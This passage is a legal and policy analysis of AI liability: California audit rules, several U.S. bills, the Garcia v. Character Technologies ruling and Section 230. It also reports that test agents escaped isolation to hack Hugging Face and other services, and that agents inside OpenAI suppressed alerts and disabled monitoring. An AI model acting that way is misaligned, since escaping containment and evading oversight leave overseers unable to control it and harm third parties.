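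### What an audit now does in a California lawsuit

If someone sues over harm from an AI model, the act makes the fact that an audit followed a recognised standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The audit is therefore evidence but not a defence, and the court does not have to presume the developer was careful.

The clause does not require the company to have passed the audit. A victim could presumably cite an audit that found problems, especially if the company ignored them. The clause also covers anyone who modifies or uses a model, so fine-tuners and deploying businesses can rely on it. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* calls the clause's exact meaning unclear but says courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. Developers could already offer audits as evidence, so the clause probably changes little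 beyond making it harder to keep an audit out of the trial.

A presumption could have done much more for them. In a negligence case the victim already has to prove carelessness, so the effect of a presumption depends on how much extra evidence the victim needs to overcome it. Suppose that courts consider $400 million of care reasonable, but a developer that can pay for all the harm has a certificate for spending $80 million. If victims overcome the presumption half the time, its yearly cost is

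$80m + 0.5 × $500m = $330m

This is less than the $400 million it would have to spend to avoid all liability, so it stops at the certified standard. It would spend the full amount only if victims succeeded more than 64 per cent of the time.

Ball suggests a softer version of his own scheme that uses presumptions. A certified developer could have full protection for smaller accidents, but only a presumption of reasonable care, or no protection, once property damage passed a threshold such as $500 million. SB 3444 in Illinois would have done the reverse by protecting developers only from the largest claims.

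### Who checks the auditors in California?

The agency must write procedures for suspending or removing a verification organisation, taking into account misleading reports, conflicts of interest, poor cybersecurity and failures to follow standards. An organisation may charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate, but the fee can't depend on the result.

Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day. From January 2029, only registered auditors may audit the internal controls a company needs for its AI systems to comply with state law. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or take on an audit if a financial or other interest would impair their judgment. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the company during the previous 12 months.

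The company still chooses its auditor and can hire a different one next time. The Gujarat experiment changed both how auditors were chosen and where their fees came from.

Auditors may also depend on a developer for access and computing power. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to investigate how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. METR used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. A smaller evaluator might struggle to investigate a developer that refused to help, though METR's reliance on OpenAI does not show that it was lenient.

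The act gave the agency until January 2028 to set its criteria. An executive order that Newsom signed on 18 September moved the deadline up to 1 May 2027, according to Mondaq. Until the agency identifies its standards, companies cannot obtain an audit that clearly falls under the clause on lawsuits. The order also asked for advice by mid-November 2026 on placing verifiers inside frontier laboratories.

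### Protection for tools that professionals use

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, a federal bill from June 2025, offers developers legal protection in return for disclosure, without requiring an outside check. It covers AI tools that doctors, lawyers, engineers and other professionals use to serve their clients. The developer must publish the model's design specification and a model card, which summarises the model's abilities and test results, and tell professionals about the model's known limits. If the developer does this, nobody can sue it over the tool's errors unless it acted recklessly or committed misconduct such as fraud.

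The doctor or lawyer remains liable for professional negligence. This makes sense for a mistake a competent professional would notice, such as a dose ten times too high, but it works less well for a hidden flaw. If a careful doctor could not have detected the error, the patient may have no claim against anyone, even though the developer could have prevented it.

### The FRONTIER Act leaves developers liable

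The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require outside evaluation but give developers no protection from victims' claims in return. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. A developer would have to hire a licensed verification organisation if, over three years, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

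The organisation gets access to the developer's records, staff and systems, and it reports to the government at least every six months. It judges whether the developer's safety measures are adequate, a stricter test than whether the developer followed its own plan. King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, prefers this approach to writing technical standards into the law, because verifiers can change their methods as models change.

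A verifier must lose its licence if models it approved turn out to have inadequate protection against catastrophe. It can keep the licence if it identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives the verifier a strong reason to report what it finds, even if the client dislikes it.

The bill does protect the verifier from lawsuits. After a catastrophe, victims could sue it only for deaths and serious injuries that it caused through wilful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. A verifier that deliberately hid a flaw would owe nothing for property damage. According to IAPP's *A view from DC a bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, an earlier draft from June 2026 also shielded verifiers.

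Without some protection, an evaluator might refuse the work, much as DuPont stopped supplying implant makers. Victims also lose less from the shield than it seems, because few evaluators could pay for a catastrophe. But excusing ordinary negligence would have been enough to address the risk of refusal, without also protecting deliberate misconduct that destroys property.

The bill would stop states from imposing their own frontier AI transparency, audit and incident-reporting requirements on developers. States could still enforce general laws that do not target AI developers, so ordinary negligence and product liability claims appear to survive.

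The bill's prospects changed in November 2026, when Democrats won both chambers of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan was revising the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict, and it would add audits of AI systems that help build new models. None of the reported changes concerns liability. Separately, Leadership Now Project, a business group, asked the new Congress for AI liability rules.

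### How large are the fines?

Fines matter more in a scheme that requires outside evaluation without offering legal protection, because the developer has less reason to cooperate voluntarily. The table gives the maximum fines under the federal bill and two state frontier AI laws, California's SB 53 of 2025 and New York's RAISE Act, as amended.

| Law or bill | Violation | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
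| SB 53 | Any violation by a large developer | $1m |
| RAISE Act | First violation | $1m |
| RAISE Act | Later violations | $3m |
| FRONTIER Act | Failing to register | $10,000 a day |
| FRONTIER Act | Breaking rules on transparency or evaluation | $1m a day |
| FRONTIER Act | Disobeying an emergency order | $10m a day |

SB 53's fines apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of yearly revenue for a company just above that threshold, and 0.005 per cent for a company with $20 billion in revenue. Fines this small could persuade a developer to publish a missing report, but not to take expensive precautions.

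The federal bill's daily fines are much larger. A year-long violation could cost $365 million, or about 1.8 per cent of revenue for the company with $20 billion. For a company that barely met the bill's $5 billion threshold over three years, it would be about 22 per cent of average yearly revenue.

Suppose the developer in the worked example publishes a safety plan that requires $400 million of care but spends only $80 million. It saves $320 million and adds $80 million to its own expected losses, so it gains $240 million a year. A full year of fines would outweigh this gain if the chance of having to pay them were above about two in three. If the chance were one in four, the developer would still profit from violating its plan.

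The FRONTIER Act would make developers comply with their own plans, so a developer could also reduce its exposure by promising less. The bill limits this by having the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for the plans. How much less a developer could promise would depend on how strict those requirements were.

Federal law could also remove the state fines. Trahan's office has said the federal package would replace the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). DLA Piper interprets the June draft similarly in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). That draft already contained the fine of $1 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), but its audit rules and limits on state laws would have expired after three years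 unless Congress renewed them.

### Cure periods and waivers

Some laws let a company avoid a penalty by correcting a violation after the government discovers it. Under the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2025, the state attorney general can sue only if the company has not corrected the violation within 60 days of being notified.

A cure period is reasonable for paperwork, because a report that arrives two months late still has most of its value. But it considerably weakens the incentive to take safety precautions. A developer could skip an expensive test and run it only if the state noticed. The expected fine would be close to zero, however large the maximum, and an accident could happen in the meantime.

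The FRONTIER Act uses cure periods more narrowly and has none for ordinary fines. Before suspending a dangerous model, the Commerce Secretary must normally give the developer a chance to correct the problem. If the danger is too imminent to wait, the Secretary can suspend the model first but must give the developer that chance promptly afterwards. Anyone who wilfully disobeys the suspension order could face up to ten years in prison.

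Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, a federal bill from September 2025, would instead let AI companies apply for two-year, renewable waivers from federal regulations. A company would have to describe the risks and how it planned to control them. A waiver would suspend the rule in advance, so the company could not be fined for the conduct it covered, whereas a cure period excuses a violation after officials find it. The effect on safety would depend on whether officials attached conditions as protective as the rule they waived.

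## The ARCH Act and similar bills: uncapped liability and a ban on indemnities

The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, would make a developer strictly liable, with no cap, once an accident became catastrophic. SB 3444 in Illinois would instead have ended the developer's liability for negligence at that point. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published the ARCH Act in July 2026 as a model bill for state legislatures.

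### Which accidents and which companies

The act applies when a developer's models kill at least 100 people, seriously injure at least 500, do more than $1 billion of property damage, or significantly disrupt critical infrastructure. Deaths, injuries and property damage add up over 12 months, even across separate incidents. If 150 patients died in different hospitals in that time because doctors followed a model's wrong dosing advice, the act would cover the deaths, whereas SB 3444 would not have treated them as a critical harm. But the family of a patient who died in January might not know that the act applied until the hundredth death in November.

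The bill declares training and releasing frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) compares them to blasting and storing explosives. Victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect, and a developer could not defend itself by showing that it followed industry practice or that the model acted unexpectedly. The developer would owe damages even if terrorists used the model to make a weapon. Victims would still have to prove that the model caused the harm. The bill does not define causation, so courts would have to decide whether one chatbot answer caused a biological attack.

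Only companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations can be liable under the bill. If several of them contributed to a model, they are jointly and severally liable and have recourse against one another. The developer of a base model generally stays liable after another company fine-tunes it or distills it, which means training a new model on its outputs. The bill makes no exception for distillation without permission, so a company might have to pay for harm caused by a rival's copy.

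Hosting providers, chip makers, deploying businesses, universities and users are exempt, and so are fine-tuners that have never trained a model of that size. The exemption covers only the new strict liability, so victims could still sue a small fine-tuner for negligence if it had removed a model's safeguards. Nuclear channelling, by contrast, generally protects suppliers from all claims by the public.

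A developer that publishes its weights must pay for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes caused by any copy or modified version within five years of release. The bill does not say whether victims of a later catastrophe could rely on the general rule of strict liability instead. If they could, the five-year limit would have little effect.

### Lawsuits and contracts

Anyone who suffers the harm can sue, alone or in a class action. The state attorney general can seek court orders and penalties of up to $5 million per violation, or more if the model disrupted critical infrastructure. The act applies even to harm in another state or country, as long as people could use the model in the state that passed the law. Courts might refuse to apply one state's law that widely.

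Contracts could not limit these claims or send them to arbitration. The act would also void any contract that requires anyone other than a frontier developer to indemnify a frontier developer for liability under the act. If an AI agent in a food company's warehouse caused a catastrophic fire, the developer could not make the food company pay the neighbours' claims. The Institute is concerned that developers shift liability to businesses that have little ability to test the model. *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Dickinson Wright, describes a leading provider's updated terms, which make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes.

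The ban on indemnities may also prevent developers from buying insurance. An insurance policy is a contract in which a company other than a frontier developer promises to pay the developer's liabilities, and the ban makes no exception for insurers. A court might read the ban more narrowly, since the bill's findings are about contracts with downstream businesses, but a legislature that adopts the bill should still add an exception for insurance.

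### What the act achieves when a developer cannot pay

The ARCH Act does not require developers to hold insurance or prove they could pay for a catastrophe. In the earlier example, victims of the $100 billion accident would still collect at most $20 billion, and the developer would spend $80 million a year on care rather than $400 million.

The act could still improve safety by making claims easier to win. Suppose victims could prove negligence only a quarter of the time under current law, because the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory. The table gives the developer's expected yearly cost in millions of dollars.

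| Spending on care | Current law | ARCH Act |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 200 |
| 80 | 105 | 180 |
| 400 | 400 | 420 |

The developer would spend nothing on care under current law and $80 million under the ARCH Act. That spending would halve the chance of the accident. (The $400 million row assumes that courts would treat that much care as reasonable.) To get the developer to spend $400 million, the state would have to add a safety rule or require insurance. The insurance would have to cover more than $60 billion of losses beyond the developer's own $20 billion, and the premium would have to depend on the developer's care.

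The act makes it harder for a rich company to avoid payment by moving its models into a subsidiary with few assets. A parent company that manages the subsidiary's AI work day to day is also liable, although passive investors are not.

### The Institute's product liability bill

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a companion model bill, also covers smaller accidents. It treats a frontier model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer. Victims would have to show that the model was defective. To decide this, courts would consider how well the developer had tested the model, how it had guarded against misuse, and whether people could realistically have stopped the model in time.

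The developer must keep its test results and logs for six years. If it cannot produce them, the court may assume they would have supported the victim's case. This makes a defect easier to prove without making the developer pay for harm from a sound product.

Joint and several liability extends to distributors and deployers whose conduct was a proximate cause of the harm, meaning a cause close enough to count in law. Distributors include hosting providers, which the ARCH Act exempts. If the developer were bankrupt, victims could collect from a wealthy cloud company that had contributed to the accident. The cloud company could seek a share from the others, but it would recover little from the bankrupt developer.

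A developer can avoid being treated as the manufacturer if it proves that someone else changed the model in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen, and that the change caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning does not count, nor does a change the developer should have known would become possible once it released the model. This bill voids only indemnities given by firms in the model's supply chain, so it does not affect ordinary insurance.

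### Proposals in Congress

The *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in the U.S. Senate in September 2025, covers almost any AI system. A developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken warranty. It would be strictly liable if the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when people used or misused it in a foreseeable way. It would not be strictly liable for harm caused solely by an unauthorised and unexpected modification by a business deploying the system.

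A business that makes such a modification or deliberately misuses the system is liable as if it were the developer. A business that uses the system may also have to pay if the developer is not part of the lawsuit because it is insolvent or beyond the reach of American courts. For example, a hospital that used a bankrupt start-up's diagnostic tool could owe everything the start-up would have owed. This gives hospitals a reason to buy from developers with enough money or insurance to pay claims, but it could also leave a hospital paying for a flaw it could not have found.

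The AI LEAD Act would bar contract terms that "unreasonably" limit liability, but it does not define the word or expressly ban indemnities from customers. A developer could argue that an indemnity does not limit its liability, because the victim can still collect from the developer. The bill would also apply to harm that happened before it became law. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* notes that this could raise due process and fairness concerns. Making companies pay for past harm would compensate victims without making past decisions any safer.

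Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, released a nearly 300-page draft of the Trump America AI Act in March 2026. The contents list her office published uses the AI LEAD Act's headings for the draft's liability rules. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability, Section 230* (2026) describes similar grounds for liability in the draft and the same bar on unreasonable contract limits.

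| Proposal | Who is liable | Standard | Can contracts limit it? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH Act | Frontier developers | Strict liability for catastrophes | No, and outside indemnities are void | Model bill for states |
| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | Developers, distributors and deployers | Product liability for a defective model | No, and supply-chain indemnities are void | Model bill for states |
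| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and deployers that modify or misuse the system | Negligence, warranty, or strict liability for a defect | Only within reason | Lapses in January 2027 unless Congress passes it |
| Blackburn draft | Developers, and deployers that modify or misuse the system | Negligence, warranty and strict liability | Only within reason | Discussion draft, not introduced by 20 March 2026 |

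Representative Lori Trahan released her draft CLAIM Act on 7 October 2026. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill would clarify developers' liability for harm by their agents and make it easier for third parties to sue. How much it would help victims depends on whether it removes the need to prove negligence and whether developers could still pass the cost to their customers.

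Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy announced a narrower bill the same month, on hacking by AI agents. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, developers would face civil and criminal liability if they had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to install reasonable safeguards. Unlike the ARCH Act, this bill would not hold a developer liable if it had installed reasonable safeguards and they failed.

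### After the November 2026 elections

Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. This improves the chances of a vote on Trahan's draft, but most bills need 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster. President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation. If he vetoed a liability bill and every Democrat voted to override him, supporters would still need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

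Hawley's support makes a bipartisan bill possible, though he is at odds with much of his party, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026). Durbin, the AI LEAD Act's other sponsor, chose not to run again, so another Democrat would have to lead the effort. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects the new majorities to push for frontier safety laws but calls the scope and timing of any legislation uncertain.

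The Institute needs only one state to pass its bills. Democrats gained full control of six more states and now hold 30 governorships. Republican states may be harder to persuade. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a Utah transparency bill passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House opposed it.

### Why make developers pay for everything?

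One argument for full exposure to liability is that developers are usually in the best position to find a danger before release, because they choose the training data, run the tests and see the results. A developer that will pay for an accident has a reason to look for dangers that no regulator has thought of. Under negligence, by contrast, a court must work out after an accident which tests a reasonable company would have run.

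Strict liability also affects whether a developer releases a model. In the worked example, the model still causes $100 million of expected harm each year after the developer spends $400 million on care. If the model's total benefit is $450 million, releasing it leaves society $50 million worse off. A developer rich enough to pay all damages would release it under negligence but not under strict liability, because under negligence the victims would bear the remaining harm.

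People poisoned in a biological attack never had the chance to bargain with the developer. If the developer and its customer could limit the victims' claims by contract, both would save money at the victims' expense.

### Punitive damages for smaller accidents

Even uncapped liability cannot deter the part of a harm that exceeds what a developer could pay. Gabriel Weil, the law professor who criticised SB 3444, has therefore proposed that courts add punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's loss) when a model causes a smaller accident that could easily have been a catastrophe. These damages would reflect the uninsurable risk the developer had taken, and the victim would not have to prove malice or recklessness. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face might qualify, because similar agents could do far more damage to a hospital or a bank.

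Suppose a developer with $20 billion in assets has a 1 per cent yearly chance of causing $100 million of harm and a 0.1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion. It could not pay $80 billion of the larger loss, so $80 million of expected harm a year has no effect on its decisions. The smaller accident happens once in 100 years on average, so the court would add

$80m ÷ 0.01 = $8bn

to the damages for it. This raises the developer's expected payments from $21 million a year to $101 million, the full expected harm from both risks. A precaution that halved both risks for $30 million a year would save the developer only $10.5 million without punitive damages but $50.5 million with them, so it would now be worth buying.

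The calculation is only as accurate as the court's estimate of the catastrophe's probability. If the court put the chance at 1 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, the award would be $80 billion, four times what the developer owns. The award could also encourage the wrong precautions. A developer would pay up to $40.5 million a year to halve only the smaller risk, although this would prevent just $500,000 of expected harm. Weil would therefore tie the award to how far precautions against the smaller accident also reduce the larger risk, which is also hard to estimate.

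American courts usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages. The $8 billion award would also be 80 times the victim's loss, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that awards of ten or more times the loss would seldom be constitutional. Legislators could change the requirement of malice or recklessness, but not the constitutional limit. The ARCH Act would not add punitive damages here, and a $100 million accident would usually fall below its thresholds.

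### Objections to full exposure

A developer with uncapped liability can insure part of the risk and bear the rest, as rocket companies do when their liability exceeds both their insurance and the government's layer of cover. Bankruptcy also limits the developer's exposure. Developers can object that no insurer would sell unlimited cover, but this objection is more convincing against a law that requires insurance, because a developer that could not find the required cover would have to stop work even if its model were worth the risk.

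This kind of law could discourage open releases whose benefits exceed their expected harm. A developer that gives its weights away may earn little from them, so it would bear much of the harm but receive few of the benefits, which go to others such as researchers and small businesses. The ARCH Act limits this problem by exempting universities and setting a high threshold for training. Above the threshold, a subsidy for models with large public benefits could preserve developers' incentive to take care better than a cap would.

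A foreign developer with no assets in the United States could ignore a judgment. The AI LEAD Act would require it to appoint an American agent to receive lawsuits before offering its system, but people could still download published weights from abroad. A strict rule could therefore discourage American releases more than foreign ones.

Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI With New Legal and Regulatory* (2025) objects that the AI LEAD Act would set back American AI and the economy. The bill covers companies of any size, and small companies can't absorb legal costs as easily as large ones. The ARCH Act avoids most of this problem by covering only frontier developers.

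Among those developers, liability without compulsory insurance favours companies with less to lose. In the worked example, strict liability costs the developer with $20 billion at least $180 million a year. A rival with $1 billion would take no care and face expected payments of $10 million. Compulsory insurance would remove that advantage, but the premium might keep the smaller company out of the market.

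Finally, strict liability can make a developer pay for a crime that someone else chose to commit. Keith (2026) reports in *Panel* that speakers at a panel said liability under existing law may be harder to establish when a user deliberately directs an agent to do wrong. Supporters of the ARCH Act can answer that criminals rarely have enough money to compensate victims of a catastrophe, and that developers can train models to refuse dangerous requests.

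This answer is persuasive if the model gave the criminal help that was hard to get elsewhere, but much weaker if a library book would have helped as much. A legislature could require victims to show that the model substantially increased the chance or scale of the attack. The AI LEAD Act offers another compromise, under which a developer would owe damages for foreseeable misuse only if the victim proved a defect, carelessness or a broken warranty.

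## Garcia v. Character Technologies: when a supplier, fine-tuner or host can be sued

The ARCH Act and the AI LEAD Act are only proposals, so American victims must rely mostly on ordinary product liability and negligence law. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (May 2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let Megan Garcia use that law to sue both the company that made a chatbot and Google, which she said had supplied technology and computing power for it.

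### What Garcia alleged

When defendants ask a judge to dismiss a case at the outset, the judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. The account below therefore relies on Garcia's allegations, which were not tested at trial.

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas developed the chatbot model LaMDA as engineers at Google. They wanted to release it in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Some employees feared that users would read too much meaning into LaMDA's text. The two engineers left that November and founded Character Technologies, whose app, Character.AI, lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities or therapists. In May 2023 Google began supplying the company with cloud computing and specialised processors in return for a note that Google could convert into shares. In August 2024 Character Technologies announced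 a $2.7 billion deal to license its model to Google, which also rehired both founders.

Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer, was 14 when he began using the app in April 2023. She alleged that he became addicted to it and attached to a chatbot based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mental health and schoolwork declined, and his therapist did not know about the app. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with the chatbot. At the time, the app was rated for children aged 12 and over.

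### Why the app counted as a product

Strict product liability in Florida applies only to products, and the defendants argued that the app was a service. Judges in earlier cases had refused to treat the ideas in video games or *Dungeons & Dragons* books as products. But in 2022 a Florida court had ruled that Lyft's app was a product, in a case where the plaintiff claimed the app's design had distracted a driver.

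The judge in Garcia's case drew the same distinction. Garcia could bring product liability claims over the app's design, such as its failure to check users' ages, its chatbots' human mannerisms and the lack of any way to exclude indecent content, but not over the ideas the chatbots expressed.

This distinction is hard to apply to a language model, because the same training shapes both its manner and its answers. The order does not settle, for example, how to treat a medical chatbot that recommends ten times the right dose. The patient's lawyer will blame a defective model, while the developer will call the answer information, which courts generally do not treat as a product.

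The defendants also argued that the First Amendment barred all the claims. The judge let them rely on their users' right to receive speech but was "not prepared" to hold, at that stage, that a chatbot's output is speech. If an appeals court decides that it is, many claims over chatbots' answers could fail even if the app counts as a product.

Garcia's negligence claim survived because the defendants, by releasing the app, had allegedly created a foreseeable risk that they could control. The judge dismissed only her claim that they had intentionally caused her emotional distress, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

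### Why Google remained a defendant

Florida courts follow the American rule on component suppliers, under which a firm is liable if its part was defective and caused the harm. It can also be liable for a sound part if it substantially participated in integrating the part into the product's design, and the integration created the defect that caused the harm. A company that sells good bolts is not liable when a customer builds a dangerous ladder with them, but it may be if it helped design the ladder.

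Working with a customer is not always substantial participation. The judge cited a case about a firm that designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn. The court in that case found that the firm had not substantially participated in integrating the seats into the cars, because most components are designed to fit a finished product.

Google argued that none of its proprietary parts were in Character.AI. The judge partly agreed, reasoning that Google had not supplied a component if Character Technologies had only used technology similar to LaMDA's, which Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and that the app could not have existed without Google's processors. Together, these allegations were enough for the claim to continue.

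This reasoning is weakest where it relies on the processors. Garcia's main complaint about the model was that it imitated people too well, but the same processors could have run a chatbot that reminded users in every message that it was a machine. A later court could read the order narrowly, as covering only suppliers that also contribute to the model, or broadly enough to cover a cloud company that only provides computing power.

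Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting Character Technologies. She had to allege that Google actually knew of the wrongdoing and substantially assisted it. Carelessly failing to notice wrongdoing is not enough, nor is providing a routine service. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a similar claim against Twitter, which ISIS had used like any other customer. The judge in Garcia distinguished Google's services because they were available only to highly sophisticated customers and, according to Garcia, Google had tailored them to Character Technologies' needs.

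The judge inferred Google's knowledge from its employees' own research into LaMDA's dangers. Goldman notes in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the judge could not yet consider evidence of what either company had done to fix those problems after 2021. Such evidence could have changed the result later. Google told Law360 that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component part of it.

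This use of internal research could discourage suppliers from studying the risks of their technology. However, a supplier that avoids such research can still be liable under the component rule, which requires no knowledge of the defect, and may find it harder to show that it took reasonable care.

### How the case ended

In January 2026, Character Technologies, its two founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's lawsuit, and they also settled four other cases (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The court dismissed Garcia's lawsuit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026).

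The case settled before a jury could decide whether the app was defective, whether it caused Sewell's death or whether Google had supplied a component. The order applies Florida law, and one trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts. The Sun Daily's *Google and Character.AI settle lawsuits over teen suicide linked to AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the parties did not disclose the terms, so the settlement is no guide to how a chatbot company and its supplier should split the cost.

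Courts may answer some of these questions in other cases. By November 2026, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm they attribute to ChatGPT, according to *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026).

### Chip makers, hosts, open-weight developers and fine-tuners

Under the component rule, a supplier's liability depends on what it contributed. Whether that liability improves safety depends on what the supplier can see and change.

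| Firm | What it can usually see | What it can change after a model's release |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Who bought its processors | Almost nothing about the model |
| Cloud company that rents out processors | The customer and how much computing it uses | Whether the customer keeps its access |
| Host that runs the model | Requests and answers, unless privacy rules or encryption prevent it | Filters, access and its own copy of the model |
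| Developer that publishes weights | Its own test results | Future versions |
| Fine-tuner | Its training data and the modified model | The modified model, if it keeps control of it |

A chip maker would be the hardest of these firms to sue. A processor that calculates correctly isn't defective just because a customer trained a dangerous model on it. The chip maker's engineers may help a customer train faster, but that doesn't affect how the model behaves. The chip maker's risk would be greater if its engineers helped design a particular AI product.

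A cloud company that rents standard machines to anyone can compare itself to Twitter in the Supreme Court case. Its position is closer to Google's if it customises the service, invests in the customer and knows about a specific danger. A host that sells access to a model under its own name has a weaker claim to be a mere supplier, because it offers the finished service to the public.

An open-weight developer publishes its model's weights, which gives other firms more than an idea to build on. If a start-up builds a medical chatbot on those weights, the model becomes part of the start-up's product, and a flaw in the model could make it a defective component. The developer could reply that software is not a product, or that strict liability should not apply to something it gave away. The developer is less likely to be liable for the model's integration into the chatbot, because it may never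 have heard of the start-up.

Suppose a fine-tuner removes the model's safeguards before the start-up uses it. The developer would argue that the model was sound when published, while victims would answer that safeguards this easy to remove were themselves a defect. Some evidence supports the victims. Researchers have repeatedly removed models' refusals with a small amount of extra training, and even harmless training data can weaken them by accident. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the original training data makes it harder to restore, but a determined fine-tuner may still be able to add it. A developer therefore has good reason to expect some users to remove its safeguards, and its last chance to respond is before publication.

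The fine-tuner has the weakest legal defence if its changes caused the harm, because it chose the extra training data and could have tested the result. A fine-tuner that sells the modified model may also count as the maker of a new product or component. But a fine-tuner may be unable to pay damages, and some publish their work anonymously, so victims may not know whom to sue.

Monitoring has limits even for a company that runs its own model. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, OpenAI published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. A cloud company that only rents out the machines would be even less likely to notice such behaviour.

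### Does Section 230 protect AI hosts?

Hosts may also have a defence under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. A firm loses this protection for information it helped create or develop. Section 230 also does not affect federal criminal law or intellectual property claims.

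In some cases it is fairly clear how Section 230 applies. If a user asks a chatbot to write a false story about a neighbour and posts it on a forum, the forum generally has the same protection as if the user had written the story. Section 230 has little bearing on an agent that breaks into a computer, because the victim's complaint is about the break-in rather than published information.

It is less clear whether the chatbot's developer has any protection for the story. The developer can argue that the user supplied the idea, but its own model wrote the sentences, so it appears to be at least partly responsible for creating them. *Garcia* does not resolve this, because the defendants mainly invoked the First Amendment and argued that the app was not a product. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes that opponents of the AI LEAD Act cite Section 230 as already offering some protection.

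It is also unsettled whether Section 230 protects a host that runs another company's model. The host didn't train the model or write the request, but its computers produced the answer. A website that only stores models for download has a better argument for protection, because the uploader provided the files. Even then, a victim might claim that the website distributed a defective product rather than published harmful information. Some courts have relied on this distinction to allow claims over the design of online services despite Section 230.

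### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet, but Fortune (2026) reports that they escaped through a flaw in JFrog's Artifactory software. They then launched the attack from an unsecured access point belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud host. Modal denied that its own infrastructure had been breached. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

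Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents also hacked four other services, and that Anthropic found three unrelated cases involving its own AI.

OpenAI is the obvious defendant, because it developed the models, ran them and controlled the test. Victims don't need the component rule to sue it. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes a complaint alleging that OpenAI ran the test without the filters it uses to block dangerous hacking, took a compromised system offline on 5 July and resumed testing two days later. If so, OpenAI had a warning and could have stopped testing. JFrog could have repaired its program and Modal's customer could have secured its access point, but neither controlled the agents.

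Hugging Face has not sued. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power and a full record of what the agents had done. OpenAI had agreed to neither by late July, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. Playtech.ro's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face* reports that Delangue said Hugging Face lacked the time and resources for a legal fight. In September the chip maker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $13 billion (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face goes from a ‘scrappy’ startup named after an emoji*). Uncapped liability gives a developer little reason to take care if it expects its victims not to sue.

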